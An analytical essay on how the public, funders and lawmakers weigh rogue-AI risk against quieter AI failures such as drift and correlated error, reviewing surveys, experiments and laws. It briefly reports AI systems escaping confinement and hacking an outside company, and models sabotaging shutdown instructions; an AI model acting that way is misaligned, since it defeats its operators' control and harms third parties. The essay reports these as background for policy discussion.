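Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, remarked that OpenAI's disclosure sounded more like science fiction than a technical report. The incident does resemble rogue-AI stories in several ways, since the systems escaped confinement, acted against their makers' wishes and harmed an outside company. It did not involve a robot army or a plan to exterminate anyone. The story appeals to communicators because it is about a real event.

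The research firm Engagious tested it on focus groups within weeks, using dial tests, in which people turn a dial while listening to a script to show how they feel about each passage. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, both with conservative and liberal men and women. The scripts started with familiar worries about AI, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks and finally to regulation.

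In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build AI, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what had happened at Hugging Face. Most people in the groups had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect", and that people stopped treating the future risks as fearmongering.

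An incident might raise more concern than a warning from an executive because people have to take less on trust. Someone who hears that Altman is worried has to decide whether to believe a man who sells the product, and may suspect him of advertising how powerful it is. Still, most of what the public knows about this incident comes from details OpenAI published.

But the firm changed more than one thing between the rounds. The second script also admitted that the risk sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood", which is very close to what skluug advised. Participants then brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and Engagious thinks the admission may have given them something familiar to compare the risk with. The better reception might be due to the incident, the admission or both. The firm also replaced a poorly received argument that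 AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better.

Separating the effect of the incident from that of the admission would take four scripts (one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone) and enough people to compare the results. Perhaps the two only work together, as the frightening sentence and the film pictures may have done in 2020. Admitting that a danger sounds like a film could be a mistake if the speaker has no real example to go with it.

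The evidence is also limited in other ways. Engagious mentions no control group and doesn't report scores or the number of participants. Focus groups are good for finding out why a message fails, but they are too small to show how the country would respond. People who are horrified by a story on the evening they hear it may also have forgotten it a month later.

In the first round, people supported all six policies in the script, including government testing of AI systems and a duty on companies to report worrying incidents, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wants those policies may therefore not need anyone to believe in rogue AI. However, conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy.

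### What people already believe

Many Americans expected AI to escape human control well before the Hugging Face incident. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll from late October 2025, reported by Android Central, 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Most people, then, probably don't dismiss the danger as fiction.

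However, they don't show that people have thought much about it. In the same poll, 61% considered it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since 61 and 63 add up to 124, at least 24% of respondents must have called both statements likely. Some were probably just agreeing with whatever sounded plausible, although it is possible to hold both views, since a machine might be hard to control without being smarter than people. The statements also gave no dates, so some people, like the students in Budapest, may have been thinking of the distant future.

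Loss of control ranks lower when pollsters make people choose between worries. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that voters lean towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control.

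## Whether fear of AI catastrophe lowers concern about other AI harms

Serious warnings about AI catastrophe tend to make people somewhat more worried about it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that this worry reduces concern about biased decisions, misinformation or lost jobs. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently make its present harms seem less serious.

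### What people read and what they rated

Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 1 in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. Nobody could join more than one study.

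Each study had four groups. Three of them read five headlines, each with the opening lines of an article. One group's headlines were about existential risk from AI, another's were about its immediate risks, and the third's were about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but be as similar as possible in tone.

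Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do. In Study 1 they rated *capability*, meaning how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem described. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how likely a problem is with how serious it would be. Someone who thinks an AI-driven market crash would be ruinous but improbable has no obvious way to answer it. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately about *likelihood* (the chance that something would happen within the next ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). In Study 3 they asked about all three.

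They also preregistered their 69 hypotheses, recording them before they collected the data. This matters on a politically charged question, because they measured 19 outcomes and could otherwise have chosen afterwards which ones counted as the test.

### Present harms stayed ahead

As intended, the existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rise was 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, as if about one reader in four had moved up a whole point. Study 3 also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was 0.31 points and the evidence for it was weaker. Without some rise of this kind, the experiments could not have tested whether fear of catastrophe distracts readers from other AI harms.

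People still rated immediate harms as more likely than a catastrophe, and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though a catastrophe could mean human extinction. The rating scale may partly explain this, because someone who gave misinformation a 9 could give extinction at most a 10.

The equal impact ratings also complicate the claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are "much more worried" about present risks. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply by someone who fears an AI takeover, points out that the ratings mostly show people consider a catastrophe less likely. A person can be more afraid of a house fire than a burst pipe while thinking the fire is less likely.

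If the distraction hypothesis is right, though, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen among people who had read about existential risk. The table shows how those ratings changed. The last column gives a rough 95% interval, the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well, calculated from the published estimates and their unadjusted p-values. For the two results whose p-values round to zero, it shows the widest possible interval.

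| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | .00 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | .22 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | .56 | −0.11 to 0.39 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | .37 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | .71 | −0.18 to 0.32 |
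| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | .051 | −0.71 to −0.13 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | .67 | −0.18 to 0.40 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, whereas most would be decreases if fear of catastrophe generally displaced other worries. The six increases are not independent pieces of evidence, because the same people gave several of the ratings. The clearest results are for the capability ratings, made on a scale from 1 to 5, where the intervals for both changes lie entirely above zero. If anything, people who read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing ordinary harm. This makes sense, since a story in which AI could end humanity also makes it sound powerful enough to take someone's job.

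After the p-values are adjusted, only Study 1 gives convincing evidence that the existential headlines increased concern about immediate risks, and there was no reliable rise in impact. "Clearly" is therefore too strong a word in the reply to the study, which says that the existential headlines clearly increased this concern, at least as much as headlines about immediate risks did.

### The one fall

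In Study 2, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points. Critics of existential-risk talk would have predicted this drop. Bias and misinformation may well seem less serious to someone who has just read about extinction, even if they seem no less likely. The weight this result deserves depends partly on the adjustment to its p-value.

A p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat anything below .05 as a finding, so when there is no effect, about 1 test in 20 produces a false finding. Hoes and Gilardi had 27 hypotheses in Study 2. If all 27 effects were zero and the tests were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one p-value would fall below .05 (1 − 0.95²⁷). For 69 hypotheses the chance is 97%. Adjusted p-values allow for this by making each test harder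 to pass. The simplest method, which is stricter than the others, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, so with 27 tests only an original value below about .002 would count.

The p-value for the fall in impact was below .005 before adjustment and .051 after it, just above the usual .05 threshold. The difference between .049 and .051 is trivial, so the adjusted result is still some evidence of a fall.

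The adjustment guards against reporting effects that don't exist, but this paper's main claim is that an effect is missing, and a stricter test makes that claim easier to support. However, the adjustment also weakened the evidence for the rise in likelihood in Study 2, which had counted against the distraction hypothesis.

A better reason to doubt the fall is that Study 3, which had a larger sample, did not reproduce it. The perceived impact of immediate harms rose by 0.11, with an unadjusted p-value of .45. That doesn't prove that the headlines had no effect, but the p-value can be used to estimate how large a fall the study could have missed. A p-value of .45 means that the estimate is about 0.755 standard errors from zero. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, is therefore 0.11 ÷ 0.755, or about 0.15. A 95% interval extends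 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −0.18 to 0.40.

A true fall of 0.42 is well outside this range, but a fall of 0.1 is inside it. The lower end is a fall of 0.18, equivalent to 18 readers in 100 each rating present harms one point lower on a ten-point scale. The five headlines are unlikely to have lowered ratings in Study 3 by more than that. It is unclear whether a drop of that size would matter. It would be trivial if it faded by the next morning, but less so if every new round of headlines added to it.

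The results of the two studies, −0.42 and 0.11, are 0.53 points apart. If the true effect were the same in both, chance would produce a gap that large in at most about one in a hundred pairs of such studies. Other differences between the studies may explain it. Half the people in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. People in Study 2 also rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while people in Study 3 rated all of them. The Study 3 control group therefore had to think about several possible catastrophes even though they had read no headlines. This could have made present harms look smaller to them too and hidden an effect of the headlines, but that is only a guess. Averaging the two results gives a fall of about 0.15 points, which is probably too small for these samples to distinguish from zero.

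### Concern when asked, and attention when not

Everyone in these experiments rated immediate harms just after the questionnaire had mentioned them, so the ratings measure concern, not what people would have thought about unprompted. A critic of existential-risk talk can accept every number in the table and still argue that such talk makes subjects like algorithmic bias stop coming up, since critics never expected readers to deny that algorithms can be biased when asked.

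An open question such as "What worries you about AI?" would test that better, because people would have to think of the harms themselves. So would a ranking, since people can rate every harm as serious but can rank only one first. Hoes and Gilardi collected some measures of this kind, including a ranking of risks by impact, the importance of other social issues, and whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development. Their article focuses on the three ratings.

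The control group is also a problem, because its members had already heard talk of extinction in their ordinary lives. By February 2024, anyone who followed the news had seen a year of it, so the experiments measure the effect of five more headlines on such people. If the 2023 coverage had already crowded out other worries, it would have done so in all four groups, and comparing them would not reveal it. Still, after that year of coverage, people rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe, so any earlier crowding out can't have been very severe.

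Newspaper readers also differ from the control group because an editor who runs a story about extinction might otherwise have run one about faulty hiring software. The relevant comparison is therefore between people who read the two kinds of headline. According to the reply to the study, existential headlines raised concern about present harms as much as headlines about those harms did. If so, the editor's choice makes little difference to how worried readers are about present harms, though those who read the extinction story would know less about hiring software.

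The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan responded to the study by admitting he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year before it came out. Hoes's summary is more modest than the paper's title. She told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. This could still happen under some conditions, such as heavier exposure than the five headlines used in the study.

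One commenter on the reply suggests that the result may hold for people who know the subject only slightly, while people deeply committed to one camp can be very dismissive of the other's concerns. Yudkowsky, for example, has complained that small modern issues derailed work on preventing extinction. Someone who spends years on one danger has a career, friends and reputation tied to it, and no short experiment can reproduce that. But the dismissiveness could easily come first, if people join a camp because they already think the other side's worries are minor.

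Another commenter notes that the study's conclusion covers only how worry about extinction affects worry about present harms. Worry about present harms could still affect worry about extinction. The experiments could help to answer this, since one group read only about immediate risks, but Hoes and Gilardi report detailed effects only for the existential headlines.

### Harms that were not on the list

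The experiments covered immediate harms that many people already knew about, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, but not drift, correlated error or gradual disempowerment. Some harms in the two groups are related. Biased hiring software can shut the same people out of many jobs if many employers use it, and gradual disempowerment would probably begin with people losing work. But a person can worry about biased hiring software without considering that many employers might use the same program.

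Concern about less familiar failures may not hold up equally well. People have read about job losses from machines for most of their lives, and five headlines about something else won't erase that concern. But most people presumably have no view about whether a hospital's algorithm has become less accurate since the hospital bought it, so a story about extinction has little concern to reduce. If rogue-AI stories do any damage in such cases, they do it by replacing the article that would have taught people about the problem. A rating scale can't detect this effect because those people were never worried about the problem to begin with.

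Using factor analysis, Hoes and Gilardi also found that answers about existential risks and answers about immediate risks formed two separate clusters. People's ratings of one immediate risk were more closely correlated with their ratings of other immediate risks than with their ratings of catastrophes. It isn't obvious which cluster gradual disempowerment would join, since people might see it as a more serious kind of job loss or as a slower kind of extinction. If they see it as a kind of extinction, headlines about existential risk might even increase concern about it.

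The experiments also do not isolate rogue-AI framing. Hoes and Gilardi describe the existential-risk narrative as the idea that AI systems could elude human control, with potentially catastrophic consequences. That is close to rogue-AI framing, but a headline can warn of extinction without describing a machine that has goals and fights for them, as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement does. A vivid story about one escaped system may hold people's attention much more firmly than a sober headline, leaving less for anything else. It may also be easier to dismiss as just a story.

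### Evidence since 2024

Independent replications of these experiments are hard to find. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) still relies on Hoes and Gilardi for evidence that fear of catastrophe does not distract individuals from other AI harms. It calls the wider question contested and leaves open the effect on funding and regulation, which an opinion survey could not show.

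The closest later test is probably the experiment in which Hou and colleagues gave 97 Americans articles about the dangers of AI. The experiment also included six questions about whether AI would match human doctors and teachers, whether people would prefer it to them, and whether it would replace human experts and human contact more generally. Taken together, the answers barely changed. The data were about seven times more likely if the articles had no effect on these answers than if they had one.

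This fits the results of Hoes and Gilardi, and the questions come somewhat closer to gradual disempowerment than those in most surveys. But asking whether people expect AI to replace doctors doesn't measure worry, since a person who welcomes AI doctors would give the same answer as one who dreads them. The articles also discussed major social harms alongside catastrophe, so the study did not test the effect of reading about existential risk alone, and it had no control group.

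Hou and colleagues also asked people to rank the user, the company that built or deployed the system, and the system itself by how responsible they were when AI caused harm. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours to a customer, who arrives to find the restaurant closed. The evidence leaned towards frightening articles making no difference to how much people blamed users or companies, but it was inconclusive about the AI itself, and the scenarios before and after the reading were different. This is mildly reassuring about failures that no one intends, because the articles might have led people to see AI as an independent actor and blame the company less. People who still hold the company responsible are more likely to ask who was supposed to check the system.

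A writing task showed a small sign of the opposite. After reading the articles, people described a conversation with a chatbot in slightly more human terms. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the data were only about 2.7 times more likely if the writing had changed than if it hadn't, which most statisticians would consider weak evidence.

Other recent related studies do not measure a trade-off. Kestin and Soares gave their Harvard audience far more than five headlines, but they asked about extinction and how much priority it should get, not about what should get less. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 trial in which Social Change Lab compared how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms. This comparison can show which harms motivate people more, but not whether hearing about one harm makes people care less about another.

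*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts with a question that could be adapted to study whether fear of catastrophe lowers concern about other harms. It asked them to choose the three risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24, so choosing one risk meant leaving out another. If the experts had chosen at random, 12.5% of them would have picked each risk on average. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%, so no single risk dominated. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, which includes some of what happens when users stop checking a system's work, came eighth, but only 20th when experts in each risk rated its severity.

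This list alone can't show whether one worry displaced another, because it records what experts worried about at one moment. An experimenter could show people randomly chosen headlines, some about an escaped machine and some about a shared error in hospital software, and then give them the same kind of list. If the escaped-machine story pushed overreliance out of people's top three, it would have crowded out attention to overreliance, even if their rating of it on a ten-point scale stayed the same.

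## Whether laws and research overlook failures without a rogue system

Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that fear of catastrophe makes individuals worry less about other AI harms. That fear could still lead institutions to spend less time and money on those harms, because a survey respondent can express concern about every harm, while an institution has limited hearings, staff and budget.

The Stanford audit shows how this might happen. It took 115 hours to check two models. At that rate, ten auditors who each work 1,500 hours could check about 260 models a year. If their agency moved four of them to testing whether the most advanced systems can escape control, the remaining six would check about 100 fewer models, even if all ten stayed as worried about hospital algorithms as before. If the legislature instead paid for four extra people to run the tests, the number of hospital audits would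 not have to fall.

Institutional choices also last longer than survey answers. An agency that takes on a new danger hires specialists in it and designs reporting forms around it. If a form covers only systems that escaped their operators, there is nowhere on it to report an algorithm that became 7 percentage points less accurate.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, since the experiments concern readers while the argument concerns policy agendas. The review suggests that human-like descriptions of AI may contribute by making imagined minds vivid, but it leaves open whether they play a causal role.

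### Money and policy after 2023

Existential risk from AI suddenly became major news in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models, and the extinction statement. This allows a rough test, because if the attention had crowded out work on present harms, that work should have lost money or political support soon afterwards.

Foundations kept funding work on the present harms of AI. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, which raised the yearly rate from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million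 for work on present harms. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, though, so they may have begun considering some of this funding before the spring.

Google searches show a similar pattern. Searches about AI ethics, algorithmic bias and copyright all rose after existential risk became news, while searches about autonomous weapons fell. Interest in AI of every kind was growing, so the rises alone prove little. After adjusting for general interest in AI, searches about copyright were somewhat lower when searches about existential risk were high, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League were somewhat higher. Most other topics showed no clear link. A lawsuit, a new product or some other event could have affected several of these searches at once.

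The evidence from government is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so its protections against bias ended because of a change of government rather than worry about extinction.

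The UK offers better support for the crowding-out argument. At the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to play down present harms, which they thought existing national and international bodies could handle better. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do the work. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. The institute's scope clearly narrowed, but the stated reason was national security, including cyberattacks and crime, so fear of a rogue system was at most part of the cause.

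These trends mostly concern harms that already had campaigners, funders and search terms in 2023. Drift and correlated error had much less backing, so a stable budget for work on bias doesn't show that these other problems received fair attention.

### What specialists put first

Research could also overlook these failures by leaving them off the list of risks. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* worked from a list of 24 categories, which other researchers had distilled from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks. The closest category to gradual disempowerment is loss of human agency, in which people hand key decisions to AI and may lose the ability to shape their own lives. Drift fits under the category for AI that fails to perform reliably as conditions change.

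Correlated error does not clearly fit any category, and none is specifically about many organisations relying on the same model. The closest category is risk from interactions among AI systems, which includes failures that spread from one system to another, but the five lenders' systems never interact.

The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, following the Delphi method. After each of the first two rounds, they saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. Each expert rated severity only for the risks they knew well. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause each of five levels of harm by 2030. The highest level was a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

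Dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks had the highest average severity, each scoring 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, followed by centralization of power at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Neither loss of human agency nor AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, the category closest to a rogue system, was among these five or among the five risks that most concerned the whole panel. But two of the five most severe risks are related to them. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm from systems with the wrong goals, and centralization of power is close to part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

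Specialists don't seem to be scarce either. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in loss of human agency and 125 in AI that pursues its own goals. The experts had agreed to answer a long survey about many kinds of risk, so these numbers don't show how research money is divided.

The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from AI risks both without new measures and with practical, cost-effective measures by governments and companies. The measures lowered the estimate for AI with conflicting goals from 17% to 9%, and the estimate for centralization of power from 18% to 11%. The estimate for inequality and unemployment was also 11% with the measures in place. The experts therefore thought that, even with these measures, a catastrophe from either of the two social risks would be slightly more likely than one from a system with its own goals.

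The difference is only two points, and a different group of experts rated each risk, so it could be due to chance. Some centralization of power would also be deliberate. But a policy that made AI systems obey their owners would leave much of this danger in place, since the owners may be the ones who gain power.

The severity scale may also have disadvantaged slow failures. It covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, but had no separate entry for people losing influence over their society. The researchers acknowledge that its thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change. A five-year limit also excludes most of a process that could take decades.

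One expert ranked loss of human agency among the three most worrying risks because they expected it to be "highly neglected" over the next five years, which might be the best time to prevent the worst outcomes. Another wrote that cheap, practical controls seldom address gradual disempowerment, and estimated a 10% chance that loss of agency would lead to catastrophe without new measures and a 5% chance with them.

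### What an off switch can stop

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters. In the poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it.

Both numbers are probably too high. Some people agree with a statement a pollster reads out because they are being polite or have never thought about it. The question about an off switch also made it sound as if it had no downsides, since it left out what they might be and who would control the switch. The statement about Congress combined two claims, so people who accepted only one could not say so. The institute campaigns on AI regulation, although it describes its research as independent.

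In five other questions, the institute made voters choose between stricter oversight and a lighter approach, and 62% to 78% chose the stricter option. Those questions were about different policies, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Support for a policy can also depend heavily on the alternative offered. When voters were asked about local data centres, 57% preferred banning them to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred a ban to allowing them with safeguards. Nobody asked voters to choose between an off switch and, for example, yearly checks on the AI that hospitals use.

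An off switch is well suited to a rogue system. If a system in a data centre begins copying itself to other computers against its operators' wishes, there is a particular system to stop, stopping every copy ends the attack, and the operators have a strong reason to do so. The difficulty is technical, because the system may resist or have copies that nobody can find. The AI Policy Institute points to controlled tests in which advanced models sabotaged instructions to shut down.

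The Pennsylvania hospitals could have stopped using their cancer algorithm on any day of the pandemic, but they didn't know they had a reason to. Once they knew, switching it off would have ended its correct prompts along with its misleading failures to prompt. They needed a way to notice the algorithm's decline and then a better tool.

A shared error is a harder case to judge. If five lenders all use one company's model, the company can withdraw or correct it for all of them at once, which is easier than fixing five different models. The institute's meanings of "off switch" include restricting a deployed model, controlling access to specialised chips and cutting the power. But somebody must first discover that all five lenders are rejecting the same people. By then, some of those people have lost the chance to buy a home or start a business, and the rejections may be in the records used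 to train a later model. If the lenders have let their loan officers go, switching off the model also stops all their lending.

In gradual disempowerment, there is no particular system to switch off. A company that switched off its own AI would lose customers to rivals that kept theirs, and a government that switched off all AI would stop hospitals, payrolls and ports that no longer had enough people to run them. One of the Delphi experts expected society to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that people would be unable to "just turn it off" and work out what had gone wrong. A government or company would also control any shutdown, so the ability to shut AI down would do little for citizens who had lost their influence over both.

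In the poll, about 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Such a delay might help with slow failures, because it would also delay the replacement of human work. But a company could meet that condition, build a perfectly obedient system, and still contribute to gradual disempowerment.

None of this shows that rogue-AI stories created the demand for an off switch. Every voter saw the same statement, and people also want to be able to stop lifts and trains, even if they have never seen a film about them. Research on blame gives better evidence that framing can affect remedies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Petersen and Almor, who found that describing AI as an agent or as an instrument changes how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. The review warns that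 people who blame the system may want to punish it, for example by deleting a "rogue" chatbot, and overlook the humans who should be held responsible.

### What current laws would catch

Much of the US debate in mid-2026 was about whether government review of powerful models before release should be voluntary or compulsory. Either kind of review could catch a model that tries to deceive its testers, but would have missed the decline of the Pennsylvania algorithm, which began after it was in use.

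The table compares three legal texts. Companies that build large models can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they meet part of the EU's AI Act. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, which include judging creditworthiness and sorting job applications. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of the most advanced models. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill.

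| Legal text | Duties that could catch a rogue system | Duties that could catch an agentless failure |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Always assess the risk that people can no longer direct, change or shut down a model | Look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health, rights and society |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Build systems so that a person can oversee and stop them | Monitor performance throughout a system's life, and make supervisors aware that people tend to trust machines too much |
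| California's law | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including a model that evades control, and report critical safety incidents | Almost none, unless the failure leads to an incident that the law covers |

California's law has the narrowest scope. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a "single incident". The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as evade its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. A shared error that harmed 10,000 people in 10,000 separate decisions would not qualify. Kasirzadeh's objection to Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe also applies to this definition.

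The EU code is more flexible. Companies must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company could also choose to assess gradual disempowerment, but it has little commercial reason to do so and would probably struggle to measure how much one model contributed to disempowerment.

The EU's rules for high-risk uses come closest to covering drift. They require monitoring throughout a system's life, which was needed in the Pennsylvania case, and they address the problem of people trusting machines too much, like the clerk who stops reading the summaries. But the rules apply to one system at a time, so the maker of a credit model could follow them without having to find out whether rejected applicants could borrow anywhere else.

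Two of the three texts name loss of control over a model as a danger, but none names correlated error or gradual disempowerment. Rogue-AI stories may have contributed to this, but there are other explanations. A single incident is much easier to write into law than a gradual change across an economy, because it has a date, victims and usually a company to hold responsible. Legislators had also seen test evidence that models can resist shutdown.

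A search limited to AI laws also makes the neglect look worse than it is. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, suggests that problems such as market concentration and the replacement of workers may need competition policy and labour protections as well as safeguards on models. Many countries have had competition and labour laws for decades, few of which mention AI. In the US, a lender must already give rejected applicants its main reasons, at least if they ask. An applicant turned down by all five lenders could collect five explanations, but no one has to compare them.

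## Whether AI failures without a villain can hold public attention

Legislators would have more reason to deal with drift or correlated error if voters demanded it, so it matters whether people can care about a failure that has no villain. Even warnings about extinction have led few people to protest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. They take the risk of extinction seriously, and they hope that laws against everyday harms would also help to prevent a catastrophe.

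### Why extinction may be the wrong place to start

They give three psychological reasons, one of which is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and cling to the beliefs they already hold. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may therefore get people's attention at first but then lead them to avoid the subject.

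People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months is 8 times as large after a year and 512 times as large after three years. Someone who expects the first four months' gain to repeat will guess 4 times and 10 times. A forecast that AI will improve itself faster and faster sounds unrealistic to that person.

People engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films help people picture one, though Trippenbach and colleagues fear that they also lead audiences to see a takeover as fiction, like superhero villains.

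They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this happens when people hear about AI. The television film *The Day After* (1983), about nuclear war, is a difficult case for their argument that reminders of death drive people away. They count it among the films that mobilised the public, and they explain its success by pointing out that millions of people in 1983 still remembered bombed cities. But if their argument is right, the film should have struggled anyway. Their account seems to depend mostly on personal experience.

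AI failures without a villain have a mixed chance of holding public attention. People can understand a rejected loan without having to think about death, and most have applied for credit or seen a doctor. But they rarely know whether an algorithm played a part, so they may not connect the experience with AI.

The advice also draws on a survey by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work. In June 2025 the foundation questioned about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but many worried about what it might do to things they already cared about: 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs, 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships, and 69% of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI.

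Two sources disagree about what the survey found on loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that concern has held steady at around 60%. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says the survey found that concern had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. The figures may come from different questions, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on either.

### Ranking 18 messages

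Trippenbach and colleagues then tested their advice on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random from the 18. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

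This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving every message the highest rating. To see how the scoring works, suppose that 100 people each see the same four messages once, and that a message's score is the number of people who pick it as most compelling minus the number who pick it as least compelling.

| Subject of the invented message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
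|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +25 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 5 | 55 | −50 |

The scores add up to zero because everyone who picks a best message must also pick a worst one. Unless all four messages tie, at least one must score below zero, even if all are excellent. The table could look the same whether the extinction message would persuade 30 of the 100 people to sign a petition and the jobs message 35, or the extinction message would persuade none and the jobs message 5.

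In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest on average and came last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes.

In a test by Trippenbach and colleagues, Americans found messages about jobs more compelling than messages about extinction, but the test can't show that an extinction message has no effect. That would require comparing people who read only that message with people who read nothing. People may also be wrong about what would make them act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom thought of losing one as a political matter, and often felt that it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues are also advocates testing their own strategy, and they used only three messages per theme.

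None of the 18 messages was about drift or correlated error. Losing jobs to machines is part of gradual disempowerment, but people can fear for their own jobs without wondering how a government would treat citizens whose work it no longer needed. The test therefore gives a reason to doubt that opening with extinction works well, but hardly any evidence on whether opening with a shared lending model would work better.

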